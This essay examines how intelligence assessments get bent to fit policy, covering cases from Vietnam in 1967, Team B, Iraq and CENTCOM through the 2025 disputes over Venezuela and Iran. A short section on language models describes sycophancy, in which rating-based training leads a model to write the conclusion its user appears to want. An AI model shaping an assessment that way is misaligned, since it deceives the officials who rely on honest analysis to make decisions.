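# AI in Intelligence Analysis and the Risk of Assessments Shaped to Fit Policy

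## What an intelligence assessment is and what it means to politicise one

An intelligence assessment is an intelligence body's written judgement about what is true or likely, with the evidence for it and how confident the analysts are. It differs from a raw report, which records what one agent heard or what was said in one intercepted call. Analysts weigh many such reports against each other and against what they already know, then commit to a judgement, such as that a missile is probably operational or that a government will probably last the winter. The official or office that asks for the assessment is its commissioner, and often its most important reader. Governments maintain intelligence bodies to learn what the evidence supports, even when that is awkward for their policy. An assessment is politicised when its judgement follows the policy instead of the evidence.

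Most of the public record concerns a few products and bodies. The President's Daily Brief is a classified summary of intelligence for the American president and a few senior officials each morning. The National Intelligence Council writes on behalf of all the American intelligence agencies. Its National Intelligence Estimates are the most formal American assessments, and each gives the agencies' coordinated judgement on one subject. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee agrees assessments for ministers. The heads of the intelligence agencies sit on it with senior officials from the policy departments.

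### From the commissioner's question to the reader

In January 2025, days after Donald Trump returned to office, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether the Venezuelan government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Curlee (2026) describes the request in *What They Want to Hear*. She passed it on as an official of the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, and writes as an open critic of the administration. By her account, the question came from Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser, and matched almost word for word the condition for invoking the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798. So the White House had a use for a "yes" before anyone had looked at the evidence.

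Officials can properly ask whether a legal condition holds, but it becomes a problem when they keep asking for material on one side of a question. In *The Perils of Politicization*, Pillar, who was the senior American intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, points out that an intelligence service can investigate only a small fraction of the questions it might. Even if each search is scrupulous, repeated requests produce a lot of material on the favoured hypothesis and little on its rivals. Officials may then mistake the amount of material for evidence, forgetting that their own requests produced it. Pillar's example is the Bush administration's repeated demand for links between Iraq and al-Qaida.

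For a large American assessment, a national intelligence officer (the senior specialist for a region or subject) next writes terms of reference, which set the key questions, the drafters and the timetable. The drafters work from material supplied by collectors, the people who run agents, intercept communications and operate satellites. Curlee warns that officials can direct collection at politically convenient targets and suppress inconvenient streams of intelligence. An analyst would have trouble noticing this, since she sees only the material that reaches her.

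Drafting offers much more room for politicisation. Pillar compares most judgements to a sliding lever rather than a switch because they are matters of degree, such as how fast an army is growing or how close a regime is to a terrorist group. The evidence usually leaves several answers open, and when no strong argument favours one, knowing what the president hopes to hear can affect which one analysts choose. In August 1964, two days after an undisputed attack, analysts at the National Security Agency, the American interception service, had to decide from unclear intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers again in the Gulf of Tonkin. The Johnson administration wanted to announce a second attack, the analysts reported one, and later research suggests that they were wrong. Wording can also slant a paper. One that calls a claim true with three exceptions may contain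 the same judgement as one that calls it false with three exceptions, but a hurried reader will come away with opposite impressions.

Several layers of managers then review the draft. Those who fear a dispute with the policymaker question unwelcome drafts harder than welcome ones, and analysts soon learn which papers get through. Sometimes managers intervene more directly. Some months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John McCone, the head of the CIA, sent back a pessimistic draft on Vietnam and told the analysts to heed the more optimistic officials who were running the war. They revised it, but the first version proved correct, and McCone apologised to them.

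For a National Intelligence Estimate, representatives of the agencies go through the text line by line, agree a confidence level for each main judgement and check with the collectors how good the sources are. This catches errors, but it also gives more people influence over the assessment, because the shared text can shift if even one or two participants change their minds.

The last chance to politicise an assessment comes when it reaches someone who can alter it, ignore it or quote only part of it. In March 2005, an hour before he was due to speak to the president, a general sat down at the laptop of Curlee, then a junior analyst in Baghdad, and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. In 2025 the National Intelligence Council found that Tren de Aragua had not entered the United States at the Venezuelan president's direction, and the chief of staff to the director of national intelligence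 pressed the Council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding.

### What counts as politicisation

Writers define politicisation differently. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, defines it as the manipulation of estimates to reflect policy preferences. It is direct when leaders intervene to change a particular conclusion, rewarding pliable analysts and threatening the rest, and indirect when they only hint at the answer they would like. Pillar's definition is broader and includes the misleading public use of intelligence, even where the underlying assessment is sound. For judging assessments themselves, the most useful definition falls between the two. It treats politicisation as the shaping of an assessment by what its commissioner or author wants to be true or wants done, rather than by the evidence. This need not be intentional, but it must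 change the assessment's conclusions, confidence, emphasis or omissions. By this definition, a minister who quotes half of a sound assessment in a speech has misused it without politicising it, although the two often go together.

An assessment can be wrong without being politicised. In 1962 American intelligence officials estimated that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles into Cuba. Pillar counts this among the politicised cases, because the Kennedy administration had publicly played down the possibility and the officials knew that a contrary finding would be unwelcome. The same facts also fit an honest misreading of Soviet caution, and the text of the estimate does not show which explanation is right. Pillar concedes that hardly any case can be proved, since nobody can show what the same service would have written under a different policy. The accusation is therefore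 easy to make, and Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, remarked that in 21 years in intelligence he had never heard anyone call an assessment biased if they agreed with it. In *The CIA and American Foreign Policy*, he adds that some papers that attract the charge were just not very well done. Michael Warner notes that policymakers and lawmakers have also used the charge to strengthen their own position in policy debates.

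An analyst's own bias may or may not be politicisation. *On the Politicization of Intelligence* (Tomes, 2015) lists habits of mind that distort any analysis, such as mirror imaging, where the analyst assumes that foreigners think as her own side does, and anchoring, where the first piece of information weighs too heavily. These habits affect even people who have no stake in the outcome, and they are not politicisation. An analyst who slants a paper because she dislikes the policy is politicising it. Gates describes a case from the early 1980s, when Secretary of State Alexander Haig claimed that the Soviet Union was behind international terrorism. By Gates's account, analysts set out to prove Haig wrong, and their early drafts left out well-documented indirect Soviet support for terrorist groups. Pillar writes of the same estimate that, after long negotiation, the final text included enough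 about Soviet aid to violent revolutionary movements for the Reagan administration to claim that intelligence backed it. The two accounts are compatible, because an assessment can be slanted against a policy in its early drafts and towards it in the final text.

Officials may also question an assessment hard without politicising it. They may know things the analysts do not, and they are sometimes right. In SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, an interview about his later book, Rovner objects to calling ordinary daily contact politicisation. Officials must still follow a rule that Tomes quotes from the political scientist Richard Betts: "policy interests, preferences, or decisions must never determine intelligence judgments".

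Applying the rule is harder. In 2011 David Petraeus, who had recently gone from commanding the war in Afghanistan to heading the CIA, proposed that the agency give more weight to the views of troops in the field when it assessed the war. Rovner reports in *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?* that soldiers did have fresher information, but that some analysts suspected the proposal was a way to make analysts share the general's optimism. A fair test is whether the official would have raised the same objection if the draft had been welcome. Pillar's unequal reviewers would fail this test, but it is unclear whether Petraeus would have.

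### Distance, closeness and the membrane

Sherman Kent gave the classic answer to how closely analysts and policymakers should work together in a 1949 book. Kent, a Yale historian, had led a research division in the wartime Office of Strategic Services. He resigned from the State Department in 1946, after it scattered his researchers among its regional bureaus and put them under the officials who made policy there. Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* sets out his objections to this arrangement. Kent thought good administration could at least partly stop policy chiefs from using analysts as spare hands, wasting them on trivial queries and letting research standards slip. But he saw no way to stop analysts, who already find it hard to reach sound judgements on difficult issues, from also worrying about which conclusion the boss would like. He therefore wanted intelligence bodies to be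 separate institutions, with analysts constantly seeking guidance from policymakers on what they needed to know.

Kent thought that intelligence too far from policy ran a greater risk than intelligence too close, because nobody would use it, though people often remember him only for urging distance. Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who reviewed Kent's book, wanted intelligence much closer to policy than Kent did. He thought the analyst's job was to help elected leaders influence events. In his view, an analyst should say which factors would decide whether General de Gaulle took power and which of them the United States could affect, rather than try to predict that he would take power on a given day.

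Gates made the fuller case for keeping analysts close to policymakers in the late 1980s, when he was the CIA's deputy director. He argued that assessments have influence only if policymakers find them relevant and timely, and that daily contact with senior Reagan officials had made the agency's work much more so. He acknowledged that officials ask carefully phrased questions, withhold information, broaden or narrow the issue and, on rare occasions, try to intimidate analysts. But what officials know may still be true and useful, and Gates relied on analysts' professional pride to keep their conclusions honest. He relied even more on Congress, where members of both parties read the same papers, though this protection works only if those members are willing to object. Gates also had a stake in the argument, since charges that he had helped to slant intelligence on the Soviet threat complicated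 his confirmation as director in 1991.

Most services have reached a compromise in which the line between policy and intelligence is what the textbook author Mark Lowenthal, quoted by Tomes, calls a "semipermeable membrane". Policymakers may cross it to offer their own assessments, but intelligence officers may not cross it to recommend policy. This rule is less help against the most common form of politicisation, because policymakers can convey a preference through a perfectly proper question.

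### Why leaders press

No law obliges leaders to follow an intelligence assessment, and pressing analysts to change one risks a scandal. In his thesis, Rovner asks why leaders do it anyway and finds the answer in domestic politics. A leader who has publicly committed to a controversial policy has to win people over, and intelligence is unusually persuasive because the public assumes it rests on secrets nobody else can see. Honest assessments come with caveats and dissents, which don't help sell a policy, so the leader presses the agencies to leave out their doubts and present a united front. Rovner calls this the oversell model. He holds that a strong public commitment and substantial domestic opposition are both necessary for this pressure to occur, and that neither is enough by itself.

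He tested the model against three rival explanations, which were that intelligence chiefs had grown too friendly with leaders, that the agencies were too close to policymaking, or that they depended on leaders for money and standing. He compared three pairs of cases: the Johnson administration's early neglect of intelligence on Vietnam and its later manipulation of it; Nixon and Ford on Soviet strategic forces; and Washington and London before the invasion of Iraq. Domestic politics explained the pattern better than friendships or organisational structure did. The Johnson pair is perhaps the most telling, since the president was the same throughout and the main change was that opinion had turned against the war. Still, the set of cases is small, and all of them are highly dramatic episodes.

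Pillar describes subtler pressure. In his experience, overt pressure is rare and often fails because it offends professionals who know they are in the right. He attributes most of the slant to analysts who know what policymakers would like to hear and work in a hierarchy with those policymakers at the top. The two views imply different remedies. If Rovner is right, moving analysts further from policymakers will do little while a leader is trying to win support for a war. Pillar thinks looser organisational ties would help, though they would make analysis somewhat less relevant, and he expects some politicisation regardless.

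### What pressure does to the information

A numerical example can show the damage. Suppose a minister has no idea whether a foreign state is building a certain weapon and puts the chance at 50%. Her analyst says "yes" in 80% of the cases where such a claim is true and in 20% of those where it is false. Over 200 cases, half of them true, he will say "yes" 100 times and be right in 80 of them. After a "yes", the minister should therefore raise her estimate from 50% to 80%.

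Now put the same analyst under pressure to find weapons, so that he says "yes" in 95% of true cases and 70% of false ones. Over the same 200 cases he says "yes" 165 times (95 + 70) and is right 95 times. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

chance that the claim is true after a "yes" = (0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58

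The minister has learned very little from the analyst's "yes". It should raise her estimate by eight points, compared with thirty if the analyst had not been under pressure. If the pressure grew until the analyst always said "yes", the answer should not change her estimate at all.

Under pressure, the analyst misses fewer real weapons, 5 instead of 20, but he raises 70 false alarms instead of 20, and his total of correct answers, counting both "yes" and "no", falls from 160 to 125. His "no" is now stronger evidence, since after hearing it the minister should put the chance of a weapon at about 14%, compared with 20% before, but she will hear it in only 35 of 200 cases.

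All this assumes she knows about the pressure. If she doesn't, she will treat a "yes" as 80% likely to be right when it is only 58% likely. Rovner stresses this harm in the interview, where findings based on patchy information carry unrealistic confidence. If she only suspects pressure, she will trust honest assessments less too.

### Language models

An assessment can also be shaped to please its reader when a language model drafts it. A language model is an AI system that answers questions and drafts documents. Its developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the predictions improve. This produces fluent text but not reliably helpful answers, so people then compare alternative answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers commonly use these ratings to train a second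 model to predict which answer a person would prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Raters favour clear and accurate answers, but they can also favour agreeable ones, especially when they hold a view of their own or cannot easily check the facts. The adjustment strengthens whatever they favour. A model's tendency to give the answer its user appears to want is usually called sycophancy, and researchers have measured it in experiments. A phrase in the request that reveals the hoped-for conclusion may be enough to shift what the model writes, even without the career concerns or pressure from superiors that a human analyst can face.

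## How conclusions were bent to policy before AI

Human analysts have careers and superiors, and the record of how these shaped assessments begins decades before anyone used AI to draft them. In the best-documented cases, the preferred answer got into assessments in quite different ways, seldom through a direct order.

### Bargaining over a number: Vietnam, 1967

In 1967 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, was fighting a war of attrition. He was trying to kill communist soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so any count of the enemy was also a measure of whether his strategy was working. That summer the intelligence agencies were drafting an estimate of communist strength in South Vietnam, and the CIA and Westmoreland's headquarters could not agree on the figure.

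The headquarters put the total at just under 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, thought it might be close to 600,000. He had spent months studying captured documents that listed far more guerrillas and village militia in some provinces than the headquarters had counted. Much of the gap came from the self-defence militia, part-timers who guarded their own hamlets, often without rifles. The headquarters had used an outdated figure for them for years. When better evidence pointed to a larger one, its officers proposed leaving the militia out of the total.

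The command had a respectable argument for leaving out the militia, since many of its members were women, old men or teenagers, and nobody could count them reliably. Adams answered that these people laid mines and booby traps, which caused a good share of American casualties. But in a cable to Washington that August, General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, also argued against counting the militia because it would push the total above 400,000 just when the command had been projecting an image of success. The press, he expected, would draw a gloomy conclusion.

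At talks in Saigon in September 1967, George Carver of the CIA reported that the officers he was negotiating with seemed to have instructions not to accept an enemy total above 300,000. Within days he agreed to terms close to theirs. The estimate issued that November put the enemy's military force at 223,000 to 248,000. It listed the political organisers separately and described the militia without giving a number. The negotiators could reach the lower total without forging a report because they changed the definition of an enemy soldier. A reader who compared it with the old total would have thought the enemy's army was shrinking.

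After the communists attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive of January 1968, the CIA raised its figures sharply. A House committee under Otis Pike, which heard Adams testify in 1975, concluded that the numbers game had kept Congress, and perhaps the president, from judging how the war was changing. Westmoreland sued CBS over a 1982 documentary that accused his command of a conspiracy, but he dropped the case in 1985, shortly before it would have gone to the jury, so no court ever ruled on his intentions.

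### Choosing the authors: Team B, 1976

An official who dislikes an estimate can also ask someone else for another. In the mid-1970s, critics of détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow, believed that the CIA was underrating Soviet forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, pressed for a competing estimate. William Colby, then head of the CIA, refused. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976, and three outside panels received the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts.

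Two of the panels worked on technical subjects, missile accuracy and low-altitude air defence. The name Team B usually refers to the panel on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. That panel's report acknowledged that the organisers had picked members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. According to Anne Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise, its members expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was 235. They also looked for a Soviet system that could find submarines by means other than sound. They found no evidence of one and suggested that the Soviets might therefore have deployed a system the Americans had failed to notice, an argument that no evidence could have counted against.

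Pipes made the serious criticism that CIA analysts wrongly assumed Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as Americans did, and the agency had in fact underestimated Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s. But the challenge was not independent, even though his team and the CIA shared the evidence. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 1978 that the choice of the team's members had settled the outcome in advance.

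Team B's effect on the official estimates is less clear. The estimate the agencies completed that winter was gloomier than its predecessors, although Bush denied that the panel was the reason. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency had overstated the pace of Soviet modernisation throughout the period from 1974 to 1986. Some of those estimates were made before the panel met, so Team B cannot account for all of the error.

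### Editing and promotion: the charges against Robert Gates

Unlike an outside panel, a manager who edits drafts and decides who gets promoted can steer a whole office without anyone outside it noticing. Former colleagues accused Gates of doing this when the Senate considered him for director of the CIA in 1991. He had taken charge of the agency's analysis in 1982 under William Casey, a director with strong views about Soviet ambitions. Melvin Goodman, a former senior analyst of Soviet policy, testified that the two men had pushed through papers to suit Casey's views and promoted the managers who delivered them. Jennifer Glaudemans, a younger analyst who had left the agency, described colleagues who had learned which conclusions would get past review.

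Much of the argument concerned a 1985 paper on the 1981 attempt to kill Pope John Paul II. The paper presented the case that the Soviet Union was behind the gunman, but gave no comparable account of the evidence against it. Gates sent the paper to senior officials with a cover note calling it comprehensive.

He answered the charges. He said that rejecting weak drafts was his job, and that analysts whose work came back heavily corrected had mistaken criticism for politics. He listed papers he had issued that were unwelcome to Casey and the Reagan administration. He said readers could tell that the paper on the Pope argued one side because its title included "The Case for Soviet Involvement." He also quoted an internal CIA review that attributed the paper's slant less to direction from Casey or himself than to managers a level or two below, who were trying to deliver what they thought the two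 men wanted.

That finding helped Gates, but the paper was slanted whether or not the managers had guessed right, and a correct guess would have made an instruction unnecessary. The Senate confirmed Gates by 64 votes to 31. A few months later he told his analysts that, in an internal survey, more than half of respondents thought managers forced papers to fit a view from higher up often enough to be a concern.

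### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

Senators on the intelligence committee, not the White House, requested the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons because they wanted a formal assessment before voting on whether to authorise a war. The agencies wrote it in under three weeks, although such papers normally take months. Vice President Dick Cheney had already said in August that there was no doubt Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

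The agencies judged that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and, if left alone, would probably have a nuclear weapon before the end of the decade. Until 2001 they had seen no clear sign that the nuclear programme had restarted. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended the nuclear programme in 1991.

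Much of the nuclear judgement depended on aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy some 60,000 of them, and in 2001 the CIA obtained part of a shipment. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The government's own centrifuge experts, at the Department of Energy, thought this unlikely. The tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for a good centrifuge, but they had the same dimensions and alloy as the casing of an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq already made. The CIA analysts replied that Iraq had specified the tubes more precisely than any rocket required, and Army specialists supported them. The tubes were in fact for rockets, but the majority's view became the main finding despite written dissents from two agencies.

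The agencies relied heavily on one source about biological weapons, an Iraqi engineer in Germany code-named Curveball. He told German intelligence that he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories that produced germ weapons. The Germans passed on about a hundred reports from him, but before the war they let only one American, a doctor, meet him. Some CIA officers came to suspect that he was making things up. One colleague raised doubts again the day before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was to present the story to the United Nations in February 2003. A CIA official replied by email that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said, and that the people in charge probably didn't much care whether he knew what he was talking about. In 2011 Curveball admitted that he had lied.

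The wording became even more certain when the agencies published an unclassified version of the estimate in October 2002. Its editors removed phrases such as "we judge" from the classified text, along with an admission that the agencies had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile. As a result, the public read the agencies' opinions as facts.

Officials also kept asking questions. Cheney and his chief of staff, Lewis Libby, went to CIA headquarters several times to discuss Iraq with analysts. The most persistent questions were about links between Iraq and al-Qaida. Richard Kerr, a former deputy head of the CIA who later led a review of its work, wrote that these requests were steady and heavy and put significant pressure on the agencies to find a connection. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation told the Senate intelligence committee that the administration's "hammering"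 was harder than any he had seen in 32 years. Michael Hayden, who ran the National Security Agency when these requests were made, told senators in 2006 that if someone asked him to find every bad thing his three children had done, he could build a damning but misleading file on them.

Hayden was talking about requests from the Pentagon's policy office, under Douglas Feith. Feith's staff also bypassed the agencies by searching through raw reports, some of which the agencies' analysts had already discounted, and drawing their own conclusions about Iraq and al-Qaida. Most accounts attribute this work to the Office of Special Plans, a unit created in September 2002, although a separate intelligence cell under Feith did much of the work on al-Qaida. In August 2002 the staff briefed Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary. In September, two days before the CIA finished its own assessment of Iraq's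 relationship with al-Qaida, they briefed senior aides to Cheney and to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser. One slide alleged "fundamental problems" in how the agencies were assessing the evidence. The staff had left that slide out when they briefed George Tenet, the head of the CIA.

The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that a policy office had acted legally but inappropriately by giving decision-makers intelligence assessments at odds with the agencies' consensus. Douglas Feith, who had run the office, called the reasoning circular because any criticism of a consensus must differ from it. He was right that officials may challenge intelligence, but his staff kept their criticism from the analysts' director, so the analysts had no chance to answer it. The aides they briefed also had no easy way to learn how weak some of the raw reports were.

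### What the inquiries said about pressure

None of the three main inquiries found that a government had ordered its analysts to reach a particular conclusion. In July 2004, the Senate intelligence committee reported that it had no evidence that officials had tried to coerce or pressure analysts to change their judgements on Iraqi weapons, and that Cheney's visits had not had this effect. The committee blamed groupthink, a shared assumption that nobody tested. It postponed the question of how policymakers had used the intelligence. Three Democrats drew attention to the ombudsman's remark in a separate statement.

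The commission President Bush appointed under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached a similar verdict in March 2005. Every analyst it asked said that political pressure had not changed any judgement. The commission added that the analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage scepticism. For example, the Energy Department disputed the evidence from the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and one of its analysts explained that the department had not wanted to say otherwise before a war. After the invasion, a CIA analyst who wanted to reopen the question of Curveball had to leave his unit, and his superior accused him of making waves.

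In Britain, Lord Butler's review of July 2004 found no deliberate distortion and no sign that policy concerns had skewed the Joint Intelligence Committee's regular assessments. He was more critical of the dossier that Tony Blair's government had published in September 2002 with the committee's authority. The dossier's judgements went as far as the intelligence allowed, and its language suggested firmer evidence than the committee had. Butler thought that producing a document for public argument had strained the committee's neutrality.

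Emails published by Lord Hutton's earlier inquiry show how one passage in the dossier was changed. A draft stated that Saddam Hussein was prepared to use chemical and biological weapons if he believed his regime was under threat. Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, objected that this supported the argument that there was no threat unless the West attacked, and asked for a redraft. John Scarlett, who chaired the committee, removed the condition. He told Hutton that he had looked at the intelligence again and that it justified the change. Hutton accepted that Scarlett had acted properly, but could not rule out that Blair's wish for a strong dossier had subconsciously influenced Scarlett and his colleagues.

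Pillar thinks the American inquiries used a method that could catch only the crudest politicisation. They essentially asked analysts whether anyone had directly pressured them. Few would say yes, because it is more shameful to admit bending a judgement than to admit an honest mistake. In his view direct pressure was unnecessary, since by 2002 every analyst knew that the administration was heading for war. The Silberman-Robb commission noticed that drafts supporting the case for war had passed review more easily than others, but Pillar complained that its members never properly asked why.

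Pillar has a personal stake in this account. He coordinated the agencies' assessments on Iraq, and his critics accused him of fighting the administration's policy and asked why he had not objected more forcefully at the time. A more substantial problem with his account is that the belief in hidden Iraqi weapons was older than the plan to invade, and governments that opposed the war shared much of it. Analysts also remembered 1991, when inspectors found Iraq's nuclear programme further advanced than the agencies had thought, and that memory alone would have inclined them to assume the worst.

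Pressure was heaviest on the questions about al-Qaida, yet the CIA stayed cautious about any working alliance, and the Senate committee found its judgements reasonable. The agencies were badly wrong about weapons, where officials and analysts largely agreed from the start. Pressure alone evidently did not overturn a judgement that analysts had good grounds for. It probably did more harm where analysts already half believed the answer officials wanted, because it left them little reason to check that answer.

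Australia provides a closer test, because two of its agencies worked from much the same foreign intelligence. In mid-September 2002 the Office of National Assessments, which answers to the prime minister, became more certain about Iraqi weapons, while the Defence Intelligence Organisation remained sceptical. Because the change was so sudden, a parliamentary committee concluded that the Office might have been responding to policy, at least unconsciously. Philip Flood, a former head of the Office who led a later inquiry, found no evidence of political influence.

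### US Central Command, 2015 to 2017

In 2014 Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, began helping the Iraqi army fight Islamic State. Its intelligence directorate had to assess how well that army was doing. Intelligence staff usually report on the enemy and leave assessments of friendly forces to the operations staff, but these analysts were in effect judging their own commander's work. In May 2015 one of them complained to a Pentagon watchdog that the directorate's leaders were imposing a false story, in which the Iraqis were performing well and Islamic State was struggling.

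The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) includes some of the edits that upset people. "Flee" became "leave", and "slow progress" became "deliberate progress". One draft described Iraqi forces losing control of a city, but the edited version said they "ceded the severely damaged city center" and repositioned troops nearby. The leaders who made the edits replied that they wanted less emotional language and proper military terms. But they often made the changes at night, after the writers had gone home, and seldom explained them.

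Three Republican congressmen on the House Joint Task Force on CENTCOM Intelligence Analysis (2016) were the first to reach a verdict. The task force compared the command's intelligence products on four campaigns in Iraq with those of other agencies and with later events on the ground. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Congressional Task Force on CENTCOM Releases Initial Report* (2016), the products that senior leaders approved typically gave "a more positive depiction" of American efforts than the facts warranted.

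According to the congressmen, one likely cause was that senior leaders regularly overrode written intelligence with what they had heard from American and allied units in the field, some of which were training the Iraqis. No interviewee could recall this information making an assessment more pessimistic. In a survey of the command's analysts and managers, 40% of respondents had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the previous year.

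This evidence is limited because the task force interviewed only five analysts, apart from a telephone call with the one who had complained, and the Pentagon supplied only some of the documents it requested. Its members were also Republicans judging a war run by a Democratic president, although the Los Angeles Times noted in *Republican House report says U.S. military manipulated intelligence on Islamic State* (2016) that they did not suggest the White House had tried to manipulate intelligence. Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also criticised the command for an overly insular process that left too little room for dissent.

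The Department of Defense Inspector General had far greater resources. More than 30 staff interviewed 120 witnesses and searched over 17 million files. They found no falsified intelligence, no "systematic or intentional distortion" and no misconduct. But 40 of the 82 analysts they asked about slanting believed that the leaders were imposing a story, or demanding more proof or extra sources for bad news.

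To test this belief, the investigators drew a random sample of 140 products from 1,301 and were able to compare the first draft with the final version for 137 of them. They judged whether the overall tone of each product had changed, then counted every edit that affected the tone.

| What changed between draft and final version | Towards optimism about the campaign | Towards pessimism |
|---|---|---|
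| Overall tone on Islamic State (products) | 5 | 9 |
| Overall tone on Iraqi forces (products) | 8 | 6 |
| Individual edits on Islamic State | 30 | 15 |
| Individual edits on Iraqi forces | 7 | 8 |

The overall tone shows no consistent slant, and on Islamic State the final versions were more often gloomier than the drafts. But twice as many individual edits on Islamic State made the group look weaker as made it look stronger. The investigators compared the average number of edits in each direction and found no significant difference at the 90% level they had set. If each of the 45 edits had been an independent coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The edits are not independent, though, because an editor may make several similar changes to one paper, so the 4% figure overstates the evidence for a slant.

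Comparing drafts with final versions can also detect only changes made after an analyst wrote something down. The inspector general found that some analysts censored themselves, holding back judgements they thought would conflict with their leaders' story, so any optimism this introduced was already in the first draft. The investigators also excluded from the comparison information that editors had added later, because they could not tell whether it was new intelligence. They found that Major General Steven Grove, the head of the directorate, valued the views of officers in the field so highly that intelligence those officers had not confirmed was sometimes left out altogether, when it could have been included with a caveat.

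Both verdicts can be correct because the task force asked whether the command's assessments were rosier than other agencies' assessments and than events, while the inspector general asked chiefly whether the command's leaders had knowingly or systematically made them so. Some intelligence officials from outside the command also told the inspector general that the command's products were generally more positive than their own, though within reasonable bounds. Each side emphasised the findings that suited it. General Joseph Votel, who took over the command in 2016, said in a statement released by CENTCOM (2017) that "the allegations were unsubstantiated". The task force, in a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, said that the inspector general's findings "echo many" of its own.

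Intent was hard to establish because almost every edit had an innocent explanation. An editor who trusted the officers in the field would have made many of the same changes as one who wanted to please the commander. Edits had altered the tone of 32 products in the sample. The investigators could tell who had made the changes, or at what level, in only nine, and could find the reason in only one. In that case, an editor had removed a statement that Iraqi forces controlled a city and had noted on the draft that the information was out of date.

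## Dismissals, retractions and staff cuts in 2025 and 2026

The investigators at Central Command could rarely find out who had changed a draft or why. The 2025 dispute over Venezuela is better documented, because one version of the assessment and some of the emails about rewriting it became public within weeks.

### The Council's assessment of Tren de Aragua

In February 2025 the National Intelligence Council told the White House that it thought it unlikely the Venezuelan government was directing the gang's activities in the United States. In mid-March Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act anyway, on the grounds that the Venezuelan government was directing the gang, and his administration began deporting Venezuelans under the act. Soon afterwards the press reported the Council's finding.

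Joe Kent, chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Council's leaders to revise the paper. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, he wrote in emails that the purpose was to ensure nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. The Council finished a new version in early April, with softer language but the same judgement. It reasoned that Venezuelan forces had treated the gang as a threat, and that the gang was too loosely organised to take orders easily. The FBI dissented in part, because its analysts believed that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

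The government released the April version in early May, after a freedom of information request. Within days Gabbard removed Michael Collins, the Council's acting chair, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her deputy chief of staff called them "Biden holdovers" and said they were removed for politicising intelligence. Unnamed officials told Fox News that whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias, but did not publish the complaints. Gabbard then moved the Council and the staff who assemble the President's Daily Brief from CIA headquarters to her own building. According to Just Security, a new group there reportedly reviews sensitive drafts before the agencies coordinate them.

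A chief of staff may fairly ask analysts to defend their reasoning, but Kent gave a political motive in his emails, one he would not have had if the draft had been welcome. Gabbard's motive is harder to document because no published order links the dismissals to the assessment. The timing strongly suggests a link, though, and her office's stated reason also concerned the two officials' intelligence work. The pressure did not change the Council's main finding, so any effect would have to appear in what analysts wrote next.

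### The early estimate of damage in Iran

On 22 June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump announced that the strikes had obliterated them. Two days later the press reported a leaked early estimate by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back only a few months. The agency had labelled the estimate "preliminary" and "low confidence", as Richard Betts notes in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, but the leak led the administration to repudiate it.

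Other bodies thought the damage was greater. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said Iran would need years to rebuild several key sites. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission estimated a setback of many years, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. These estimates could differ partly because the bodies measured different things, since Iran might be able to enrich uranium at a new site long before it had rebuilt the old ones.

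On 22 August Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The Pentagon gave no detailed explanation, and officials told reporters only that Hegseth had lost confidence in him. There is no public evidence that anyone asked the agency's analysts to change their estimate.

Curlee treats it as settled that the administration fired Kruse over the estimate, but the evidence is circumstantial. The president had publicly rejected the agency's work, and the Pentagon offered no other specific reason for the firing. But the firing came two months after the estimate, and on the same day Hegseth also removed two admirals who had no part in the dispute. An analyst at the agency could easily reach Curlee's conclusion and act on it, whether or not it was correct.

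### The administration's case and the 2017 assessment

Gabbard and Ratcliffe say that career officials slanted intelligence against Trump for years and leaked it when that suited them, and that new leaders therefore had to remove the people responsible and correct the record. Ratcliffe told a cabinet meeting in April 2025 that he was restructuring the CIA to get rid of the politicisation that "bad actors in the past" had caused. That month Gabbard set up a Director's Initiatives Group to look for politicisation, leaks and waste.

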